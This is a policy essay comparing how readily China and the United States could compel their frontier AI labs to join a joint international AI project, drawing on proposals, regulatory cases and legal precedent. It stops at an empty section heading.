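# Could Beijing Contribute Its AI Labs to a Joint International Project More Easily Than Democracies Could?

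## What it would mean to contribute an AI lab

A joint AI project is an organisation that several governments run together to develop frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest capability reached so far. It would replace the separate national developers, or at least stay ahead of them. Most people who propose one want to end a race. If the United States and China each fear that the other will be first to build AI that gives a decisive military and economic advantage, both have a reason to hurry and to skimp on safety work. A shared developer would remove much of that reason. Companies hold most of the researchers, chips and models at the frontier, so a joint project can hardly start without bringing those companies in.

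A common assumption about that step is that China's party-state, the system in which the Communist Party directs government bodies and reaches into private firms, could simply order its labs to join, while a democratic government would have to bargain with owners, courts and a legislature. Lee and Hedlin make a related claim about safety oversight in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, writing in October 2026 that Beijing, unlike Washington, faces no political obstacles. The assumption may well be right within limits, but those limits depend on what "join" involves, and the existing proposals are vague about that.

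### Two designs for a joint project

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries merge one leading lab each, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a joint lab they call "OpenSeek". They argue that a country in the lead could end the race at any moment by giving its rival each new model, because a trained model is software that can be copied at almost no cost. But the leading country could also secretly keep a better model for itself. A joint lab would solve this problem as long as it remained the best in the world, because each government that received its models would know that it was at the frontier too. Both governments would direct their AI investment into the lab, which would train one base model and tune a version for each political system. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models (inference compute)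 roughly equally.

Goldstein and Salib call the lab a merger of talent, knowledge and intellectual property, but they describe recruitment, with the highest pay, the most impressive colleagues and the largest resources as the draw. A merger needs the owners' agreement, or something that overrides it, and transfers everything the company holds. Recruitment needs only the agreement of the people recruited, and it leaves both companies in operation, with their weights, chips and remaining staff. Goldstein and Salib don't discuss a price, shareholders or the legal instrument either government would use. They also don't address the labs outside the merger, such as Anthropic and Google in one country and Alibaba and Moonshot in the other. If those labs carry on, the joint lab must stay ahead of all of them every year for the argument to hold.

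*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, instead proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the international body that set up the first global network of communications satellites. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip supply chain depends on. The United States would hold a majority of the votes. The plan encourages China to join but does not make it a founder, because the United States would presumably not agree to that. It also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

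Here a company would take part as a contractor. The project would hire one or more developers (Forethought mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, and own the resulting models. Companies could also buy non-voting shares. The work is attractive enough that at least one good lab would presumably want it. Labs that do not get the contract are harder to deal with, because member states also promise to stop frontier training outside the project. Under the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix, a member may still train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations in a training run) if the project approves and can check that the model is not acquiring the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The draft does not cover how a government would get an unwilling company to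 comply, or what it would owe the company afterwards.

Under this plan, China could be a full member without any Chinese lab joining the project. China would contribute money, goods or services, and its labs would either stop or ask permission. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents the plan as tentative work in progress, and Forethought does not currently intend to pursue this line of research further.

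"Contributing a lab" can mean putting something into the joint project, ceasing to do the same thing at home, or both. OpenSeek depends mostly on what the two countries put in, while Intelsat for AGI depends mostly on what its members stop doing at home.

The wider literature has the same gap about companies. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list about 400 research questions, including how a centralised US national project could bring in other AI projects, domestic and foreign. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closer to an answer, though for a project of the United States and its allies. He calls a US–China project "neither feasible nor desirable" because of the military uses of frontier AI and the risk of espionage. His allied project would begin with a pilot. If that went well, the project would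 absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers would give it priority for the newest chips and might eventually sell them only to it. A company could still refuse to join, but it could not then stay at the frontier. This would put pressure on companies without ordering them to join, but it works only for governments that control the supply of chips.

### Where matters stand

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any government is negotiating a merger of labs. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping last met, in Shenzhen in November, they reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on his return that American labs needed to keep their lead. The two governments' new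 AI dialogue covers testing practices and a channel for incident alerts (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Elon Musk has suggested that the top firms of both countries evaluate one another's models before release (Ruberry, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, 2026). In a joint statement that neither the United States nor China had signed, 22 leaders asked for an institution that sets standards and enables verification, but they did not mention building models together (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

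The closest thing to pooling is a joint non-profit lab that seven European countries, including France and Germany, launched on 2 December. Its backers put the first phase at over a billion euros, though part of that is computing time and engineering help, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year on public machines for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. For comparison, Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of high-end chips. The lab will recruit its own researchers, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start. No existing developer is merging into it, so the states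 have only the easier task of offering something they already control.

### The parts of a lab

Belfield lists chips, talent, data and energy as what a frontier training run needs. An operating lab has other parts too, and a government order would work much better on some parts than on others.

The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the simplest part of a lab to contribute. They are stored in files, which an official with legal authority and one cooperative engineer could copy to another country. For several Chinese labs this would add little, since they already publish their weights. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* lists Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek among the open-weight models that anyone can download and adapt. Only unreleased models would be a real concession, and even then the state would not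 give up the weights, since it would be sharing a copy.

A lab can also hand over its code and training data as files. The know-how that makes them useful is harder to transfer, such as why the team abandoned an earlier approach or which warning signs in a long training run are harmless. Engineers write some of this down. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and documents do not fully capture. It is passed on only when the people who have it explain things to colleagues, and in a merged lab those colleagues would until recently have been competitors from a rival power.

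Staff are therefore the difficult part. A government may be able to assign people to a new employer, or make it hard for them to leave, and it can check that they turn up. It has much less control over whether a researcher volunteers an idea that saves three months of work, which is presumably why Goldstein and Salib rely on pay and prestige.

Computing power is different again, because two users cannot run different jobs on the same chip at the same time, so the giver loses whatever the receiver gains. A government can order hardware to be shipped or hours to be reserved on machines that stay where they are, but either way the machines need electricity and competent operators. In a US–China project, the American side would probably give most of the computing power. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and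 that China's own chips are probably many years behind. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits further, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent capacity. An equal split of inference compute would therefore require Washington to give China computing power that it is currently trying to withhold.

A lab also needs capital. A state can commit its own money and press state banks and funds to invest, but it cannot make private investors, especially foreign ones, want a stake in the next funding round. Belfield argues for letting companies profit from a joint project partly because they and their backers already put in tens of billions of dollars willingly.

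Legal control, finally, means shares, votes, patents and the right to appoint the management. A government order can transfer this part more completely than the others, at least on paper, and the transfer is usually called nationalization (the state's taking of ownership or formal control). Legal control also guarantees the least about the other parts. A government that owns the company owns the weights and the chips, but its employment contracts are with people who may leave.

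### The labs and their owners

The best-known AI developers in both the United States and China are companies, not state bodies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists six American firms. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and the other five are known in AI chiefly for developing their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are publicly traded companies whose founders hold shares with extra votes. SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, has absorbed his AI company xAI. In China, Alibaba and Tencent are publicly traded internet groups, and ByteDance is a privately held one. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the fund's co-founder runs DeepSeek. Moonshot is a start-up with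 outside investors. Zhipu and MiniMax began the same way and listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

### What "easily" could mean

The assumption that Beijing could contribute its labs more easily usually rests on a count of veto players, the people or bodies whose consent is needed before a policy can change. The political scientist George Tsebelis made the term standard, and his main claim is that change gets harder as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move apart. A US president who needs Congress to pay for a project faces at least one. Lee and Hedlin list the Chinese agencies that share AI oversight as the Cyberspace Administration, two ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission and others. These agencies are probably not veto players in the strict sense, since the top leadership can overrule them, but they can cause delay.

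But a researcher is not a veto player either, in Beijing or in San Francisco. Nobody needs her consent for the decision to merge her lab, and the merger can still fail because of her. Counting vetoes therefore tells us about one kind of ease and rather little about the rest. Four measures are more useful than the single word:

- Speed of the decision: the time from a leader's resolve to an instruction that binds the companies.
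- Completeness: how many of a lab's parts, and how many of the country's frontier labs, actually reach the project, and whether comparable work stops at home where the agreement requires it.
- Whether the lab still works afterwards, the test being whether the pooled staff can train the next frontier model on roughly the schedule they would have kept apart. Security alone could hurt here. Belfield expects that protection against hostile states, with intrusive vetting, travel limits and windowless rooms, would severely affect recruitment, retention and the pace of research.
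- Duration: how long the contribution lasts before the state withdraws it, starves it or quietly rebuilds what it gave away.

A government can do well on one of these and badly on another. The European lab was launched at a summit, but each country's participation still has to go through national procedures, and the computing offer lasts only five years. Which measure matters most also depends on the project's design. For OpenSeek, it is whether the lab still works, because a joint lab that falls behind no longer assures either side that it is at the frontier. Intelsat for AGI could replace a mediocre contractor, but it would fail if a large member's own labs kept training models.

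## The case that Beijing could order its labs to join

Very few people in Beijing could block the decision to join. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, could make it in one meeting, and Xi Jinping could probably make it beforehand. The legislature approves what the leadership puts to it. A company that objected could not expect much help from the courts either, because China's Administrative Litigation Law lets people sue government agencies but excludes acts of state such as defence and diplomacy. A joint AI project with the United States would count as diplomacy under almost any interpretation.

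Beijing usually wouldn't need to seize anything, either. Officials decide whether a lab may release its model, which chips it may import and whether its founder may leave the country. After the 2020–2022 crackdown on technology companies, founders can have little doubt that officials use such powers, so most would presumably agree at the first serious request. This argument seems right about whose consent Beijing needs, but it doesn't establish what the labs would contribute to the joint project.

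### One instruction, from the top to the lab

Suppose the Standing Committee decides that a private start-up in Beijing, with a frontier model and some foreign shareholders, will join an international project within six months. The decision would go first to a party commission, most likely the Central Science and Technology Commission, set up in 2023. That commission ranks above the ministries, so it could settle a dispute among them over who was in charge.

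Officials would probably tell the founder in person. Chinese regulators often summon executives for a talk, a practice known as *yuetan*. The Cybersecurity Law expressly allows this when regulators find a serious security risk in a company's network, but they also do it without citing a law. Officials at such a meeting could explain what the country expected and ask when the company could start, without having to put any of it in writing.

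If he stalled, several agencies could make the delay expensive:

- **Model registration.** The Cyberspace Administration could hold up his next release. Under interim measures from 2023, providers of generative AI services that might sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.
- **Data and security reviews.** Regulators could open an investigation into how the company handles data. The Data Security Law of 2021 makes the result of a national security review final.
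- **Computing.** The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, could leave his chip application at the bottom of the pile. It approves each purchase of Nvidia's H200 chip separately, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The Foreign Trade Law lets the government restrict imports for national security or to build up a domestic industry. Local officials could also withhold the subsidised computing vouchers that RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of China's industrial policy for AI, counts among the state's tools.
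- **Procurement.** Ministries and state-owned companies could stop buying from him. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes how procurement mandates and informal guidance already steer state-linked cloud providers away from Nvidia. The state can instruct its own companies as their owner, so it needs no special law.

Other pressure would come from inside the company. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors, and a state fund has a stake in DeepSeek. Such rights come from ordinary company law and the shareholders' agreement. The Company Law also requires firms to provide the conditions a party organisation needs for its activities. The party secretary of a private start-up doesn't normally run it, but he can report which managers are stalling.

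The lab would then need permission to send its technology abroad. China's export controls may cover models, source code and training methods. A company selling itself to a foreign buyer could wait a long time for approval, but here the government would be approving its own plan. The Exit and Entry Administration Law also lets officials stop citizens from leaving if their departure might harm national security, but the same officials could let the lab's researchers go.

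Each of these levers puts pressure on the founder to sign, but none can bring a lab into the project without his signature. If he never signed, the state could turn to the constitution, which allows it to expropriate private property in the public interest and pay compensation. Whether the founder signed or the state expropriated the lab might make little practical difference to the shares and patents, but it could matter a great deal to the staff.

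### Orders to stop something

The best-documented order of recent years concerns Manus, an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Butterfly Effect, the Chinese start-up behind it, moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. It also cut most of its staff in China and stopped serving users there, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. In December 2025 the American company Meta announced that it was buying Butterfly Effect, by then formally a Singaporean company, for about $2 billion. The deal closed early in 2026.

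Chinese regulators began reviewing the purchase in January anyway. In March they barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to Financial Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April the NDRC announced that the office for foreign investment security review had prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to revoke the deal (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). The NDRC hosts that office and leads it jointly with the commerce ministry under the review rules, MOFCOM's *外商投资安全审查办法* (2020). The Foreign Investment Law makes the office's decisions final, so Meta could not challenge the order in a Chinese court.

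Unwinding the deal took about four months. At the time of the order, a person briefed on the decision had wrongly told the Financial Times that a completed deal is hard to unwind and that the order was mostly a warning to others, with some leverage for the coming Trump–Xi summit. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by mid-June. Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again, with its founders in charge. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that Tencent, ZhenFund and Sequoia China, all earlier shareholders, bought it back from Meta for $2 billion. Users temporarily lost some access and had to back up and restore their data.

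The main facts are well sourced, since the order is public and Manus confirmed the outcome. The buyback price comes from Caixin's reporting. Beijing's motives are less certain, because the NDRC gave no public explanation beyond the order, as Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus annonce reprendre ses activités de manière indépendante* notes. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, infers from the circumstances that the authorities wanted to keep the technology, the data and the engineers out of American hands, and that they saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade review. He concludes that investors should expect Chinese regulators to look at where a company's technology and people came from, wherever it is registered.

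A foreign holding company would therefore be poor protection for a Chinese lab that did not want to join a joint project. But Beijing's reach probably depended on its leverage over the people and companies involved. Two founders were in China and could not leave, Tencent is a Chinese company, and Meta earns a good deal from Chinese exporters who advertise on its platforms. A researcher who already lives in California, with no business or close family in China, would be much harder to recall. Complying with the order was also fairly simple, because everyone only had to return to an arrangement that had worked a few months earlier. And Manus is not a frontier lab, as its value lies largely in coordinating several models to complete a task.

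Beijing's instructions about Nvidia chips were far less formal and reached far more companies. From about August 2025, without announcing a ban, it blocked purchases of the H20, a weaker chip that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell. In January 2026, the week the US government formally approved exports of the much faster H200, Chinese officials told customs agents that the chip could not enter the country. On 13 January they also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. *China's customs agents are told Nvidia's H200 chips not permitted*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, quotes a source who called the wording "so severe that it is basically a ban for now". By then, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total. In May, Nvidia's chief financial officer said that the H200 had not yet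 brought in any revenue from China.

Beijing relaxed its policy in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Soaring demand for computing power contributed to the change. Analysts consulted for Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips. The US had cleared each buyer for up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, which cites the Financial Times.

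Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources, and the Chinese agencies did not answer Reuters' questions. Still, three news organisations with their own sources describe much the same policy, and Nvidia's missing revenue fits it. Without a written rule, officials can easily deny giving such instructions, and outsiders can't easily check the denial. Deng reports in *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'* that after the Manus decision an NDRC spokesman said, "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment".

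The chip episode is strong evidence that Beijing can hold back companies that badly want to buy something, but customs officers did part of the enforcement, so it tells us less about how far the companies would have obeyed on their own. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would require members of a joint project to stop large training runs at home. That is also an order to refrain, enforced partly through hardware that officials can count, and Beijing has recently shown that it can issue and enforce an order of this kind. Its difficulty was that it wanted both to protect its chipmakers and to have its labs keep up with the American ones, and after about six months it gave up some of that protection to help the labs.

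In July 2026, Huang and Li reported in the Wall Street Journal that Chinese officials were discussing a further restriction with the leading labs, a stricter review of models before release. If a review found sensitive technology in a model, the lab might have to delay publishing it or withhold it from some users, such as foreign entities. Officials were also considering tighter limits on technology exports and on foreign investment in AI companies. The unnamed sources said the talks were at an early stage, so no lab had yet received an order that it could obey or resist.

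No regulator can get back the open weights that people abroad have already downloaded, so a restriction could cover only future models. The officials also had to consult companies and researchers to find out where China had a technical edge. They would have the same problem with a joint project, because a ministry can demand a lab's most valuable methods but may need the lab to identify them.

### An order to make something work

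The clearest recent attempt to direct how a frontier lab builds its models involved DeepSeek. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that the authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after the success of its R1 model that January. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on the Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with help from Huawei engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. James reports the same outcome but does not identify who pressed DeepSeek to switch. He also mentions an unconfirmed leaked transcript, according to which only 16,000 of the 200,000 Huawei chips wanted had arrived.

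It is unclear how close this came to an order. "Encouraged" might mean anything from a suggestion to a threat, and neither DeepSeek nor any agency has published an instruction. The result is easier to believe because it matches what happened at other developers. RAND found in June 2025 that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware. According to Goel, most Chinese labs still trained on Nvidia chips more than a year later and used domestic ones mainly for inference.

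As far as the reports show, DeepSeek did what the officials wanted. It tried, with help from the supplier, but the hardware and its software weren't good enough. If the leaked figures are genuine, there were also too few chips. So the episode doesn't prove that commands don't work on frontier research, and it doesn't show researchers quietly withholding effort, which is the main worry about a forced merger. It does show that a company can obey an order to train a good model on a particular chip and still fail, whereas obeying an order not to buy a chip is enough to achieve what officials want. When the training fails, officials who don't understand the work may find it hard to tell bad luck from half-hearted effort.

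The Chinese state has also made difficult technology succeed. It tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and later built its own space station. Defenders of the ordinary assumption can reasonably cite both, but the main organisations in those projects already worked for the state. Beijing did not have to take a working company from its private owners and combine it with a competitor from a rival country. The DeepSeek case is not a close match for that either.

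### The merger that has not happened

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which Beijing gives such an order. In the scenario, China's leader drops his earlier reluctance in mid-2026 and begins to nationalise AI research. The companies start by sharing information. Over about a year the best researchers join a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and pool their algorithms, data and computing power. The state builds them a secure site next to the Tianwan nuclear power station and sends it more than 80 per cent of the country's new AI chips.

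Mid-2026 has passed with no public sign that the scenario's merger has begun. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) have kept releasing rival models. In August, regulators let ByteDance and Tencent have small batches of H200s of about the same size, with other companies next in line, which is close to the opposite of sending most new chips to one place. The nearest real counterpart is probably the National Integrated Computing Network, which RAND describes as a plan to pool capacity across public and private data centres, but it leaves the labs separate. The scenario may still prove partly right, because its merger would not be complete until about mid-2027 and the first step, an exchange of information between companies, could happen in secret.

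The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) gives a reason to expect that neither government will. It calls the idea that Beijing could nationalise its labs overnight "both partly true and mostly misleading". The idea is partly true because China has far more power over private companies than the United States has. But Beijing already has so many ways to direct a lab that it has less need to own one. Ownership could also do harm. The leading labs depend on elite engineers, open research networks, paying customers and the freedom to experiment, and a nationalised lab that lost its best people might fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. The essay therefore predicts that Beijing will try to steer labs before seizing them, by building up infrastructure, standards and state purchasing around companies that stay formally independent.

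The essay says Beijing might go further if a lab became indispensable and still resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious security or political incident, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan. Beijing might also do so if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on firms with interests of their own, or if it lost control over computing, for instance because labs moved their work to clusters abroad. Even then, the essay expects tighter licensing, mandatory government access and partnerships with state firms or national labs before any formal takeover.

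The argument needs stronger evidence of what China's leaders think. The essay infers their views from policy documents that stress talent, pay reform and support for private firms, but governments often praise private enterprise while obstructing it. Still, later events fit the essay better than they fit *AI 2027*. When Meta had to give up Manus, the company went back to private shareholders, and the government did not take it over. RAND also credits private companies with most of the growth in Chinese AI, which Beijing would risk by taking them over.

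But Beijing could prefer steering and still bring a Chinese lab into a joint project. One of the essay's intermediate steps, a partnership with a national lab, is already close to a contribution. Beijing could make a state institute the formal member and tell a private company to lend engineers and license its models to the institute, without changing who owns the company. If the founder refused, the lab would meet the essay's first condition for harsher treatment, which is being indispensable and resisting guidance. The essay's argument is therefore better evidence of how Beijing would begin than of how far it would go.

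### What the cases support

Speed is the strongest evidence for the assumption about Beijing. Chinese officials restricted the H200 in the same week that Washington formally approved its export. The Manus order is probably a better guide to a merger because it involved contracts, owners and customer data. It took about four months to issue and about another four to carry out, which is slower than the word "order" suggests but quick for reversing a completed $2 billion purchase across three countries.

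The cases partly support the assumption about completeness. Beijing can evidently reach shares, chips and founders, including some that a company has tried to put beyond its control, and it could very likely make labs stop visible work in China. Nobody has tested whether it could extract know-how that officials can't identify for themselves.

There is almost no evidence on whether a lab would still function after joining. DeepSeek's failed training run is slight evidence that it would not, though the chips seem to have been the main problem. If Beijing could easily order a lab to join, it could also withdraw the lab about as easily. The Nvidia rules changed direction within six months, and no legislature or court had to approve either the restriction or its relaxation.

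## What democratic governments can make their labs do

An American president can stop a lab at least as fast as Beijing can. On 12 June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's two newest models off the market with a single letter, without asking Congress or a court. But in February the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic lift two restrictions on its models, and after nine months of pressure the company still has not lifted them. Forcing a lab into a joint project would be much more like the Pentagon's demand than the June letter, and would face larger legal obstacles.

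### The Fable 5 letter

In a letter to Anthropic, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of the company's models without a licence. The order covered Fable 5, which was on general release, and Mythos 5, a closely related model with fewer guardrails, and it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate American users from foreign ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. It complied even though, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given it only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards, and other public models could do the same things.

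According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the department relied on a clause about emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that, unlike licences, these letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to single companies. Such letters are fairly similar to Chinese regulators' practice of summoning a founder for a talk, but Anthropic published its objections the same day, and legislators questioned the responsible official in public the next month.

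The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). OpenAI complied without a letter when the White House asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*), though its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking the customers" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

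The legal basis is less certain than the result suggests. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that export controls normally cover things that cross a border, whereas these models' weights stayed on servers in the United States. Officials can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but it is unsettled whether letting a foreigner use a model counts. Anthropic negotiated, and the government withdrew the controls before any judge ruled on them.

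Export controls keep technology from foreigners, but a joint project with China would have to share it with them. The Commerce Department could license that sharing quickly, but a licence wouldn't oblige a company to share anything. The controls are somewhat better suited to enforcing the limits on domestic training in Forethought's plan. The June letter restricted the use of two finished models, not the training of new ones, though a licence requirement for foreign researchers could cripple a training run at most American labs.

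### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September it demanded permission to use them for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to a company court filing summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he refused, officials would declare the company a supply-chain risk and invoke the Defense Production Act to use the software anyway (Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026)). The two threats are hard to reconcile,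 because the Pentagon would be using the Act to obtain a product that the label is meant to exclude.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets a president allocate materials and facilities, and require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that its use against Anthropic would depend on what the government demanded, because the statute's ambiguities could favour either side. Ordering the Claude service that Anthropic already sells is close to the Act's ordinary use. Ordering the weights, or a version retrained for the Pentagon, would be harder to defend. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic doesn't sell its weights.

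Hegseth never tested this. By that Friday, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Act and moved to the supply-chain label. Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 4 March Hegseth sent formal notices under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation because the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks, and held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

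On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

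The Pentagon has shown that it can punish a lab. Its contractors may not use Claude on Pentagon work, and Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business. But the company kept both of its restrictions. In October it agreed to sell Claude to civilian agencies at a 40 per cent discount (Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*). On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in a Nasdaq listing, the most any company has ever raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A Chinese founder probably could not defy the defence ministry in public and hold a record share sale nine months later.

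The case probably understates what Washington could do in an emergency. The Pentagon could walk away because it had other suppliers. A government that needed one particular lab for a joint project would have more reason to keep pressing and test how far the law lets it go.

### If a president tried to take a lab

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a steel strike hours away, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. A district judge ruled against the seizure three weeks later. The Supreme Court agreed on 2 June, by six votes to three, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave the president this power. Justice Jackson's separate opinion set out what is now the standard test, under which a president's power is greatest when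 Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes.

Truman could have turned to the Defense Production Act, which then included a power to requisition property, but his lawyers told the Court that its procedure was too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. A section of the military draft law still allows a president to take over a plant that refuses certain compulsory orders, but only if the orders are for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear programme. A research project shared with China would be very hard to fit within that limit.

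The mills went back to their owners after about eight weeks with little lost, but a lab might permanently lose exclusive control of its weights. If officials copied them to a foreign partner before a judge intervened, a later ruling could return the company to its owners but could not make the weights secret again. The courts can therefore protect a lab only if a judge issues an injunction within days, which is possible, and the engineers wait for it before copying the weights.

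The Fifth Amendment lets the US government take private property if it pays "just compensation", which courts usually measure by market value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Taking a lab could therefore be very expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private funding round, about what the United States spends on its military in a year. A permanent fund pays court judgments against the government, so a president with legal authority to take the company could in theory do so before the government paid for it, though a bill that large would soon involve Congress.

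Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a less direct route. A president might use the Defense Production Act to direct computing resources to a government project until nobody else could train a frontier model. The government wouldn't need to own any labs, and the approach resembles Belfield's idea of giving an allied project priority for chips. She says that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow it, but its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. To control the general market for chips, the president would have to find that they were scarce, essential to national defence and not obtainable without seriously disrupting ordinary buyers. That finding is plausible for a military project, but less so for one that gives half the computing power to China.

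Security classification doesn't help much either. The executive order that governs it lets the government classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so the government generally needs a contract with the lab first. Classification would also make the lab's work harder to share with Chinese colleagues.

### Congress, treaties and the next president

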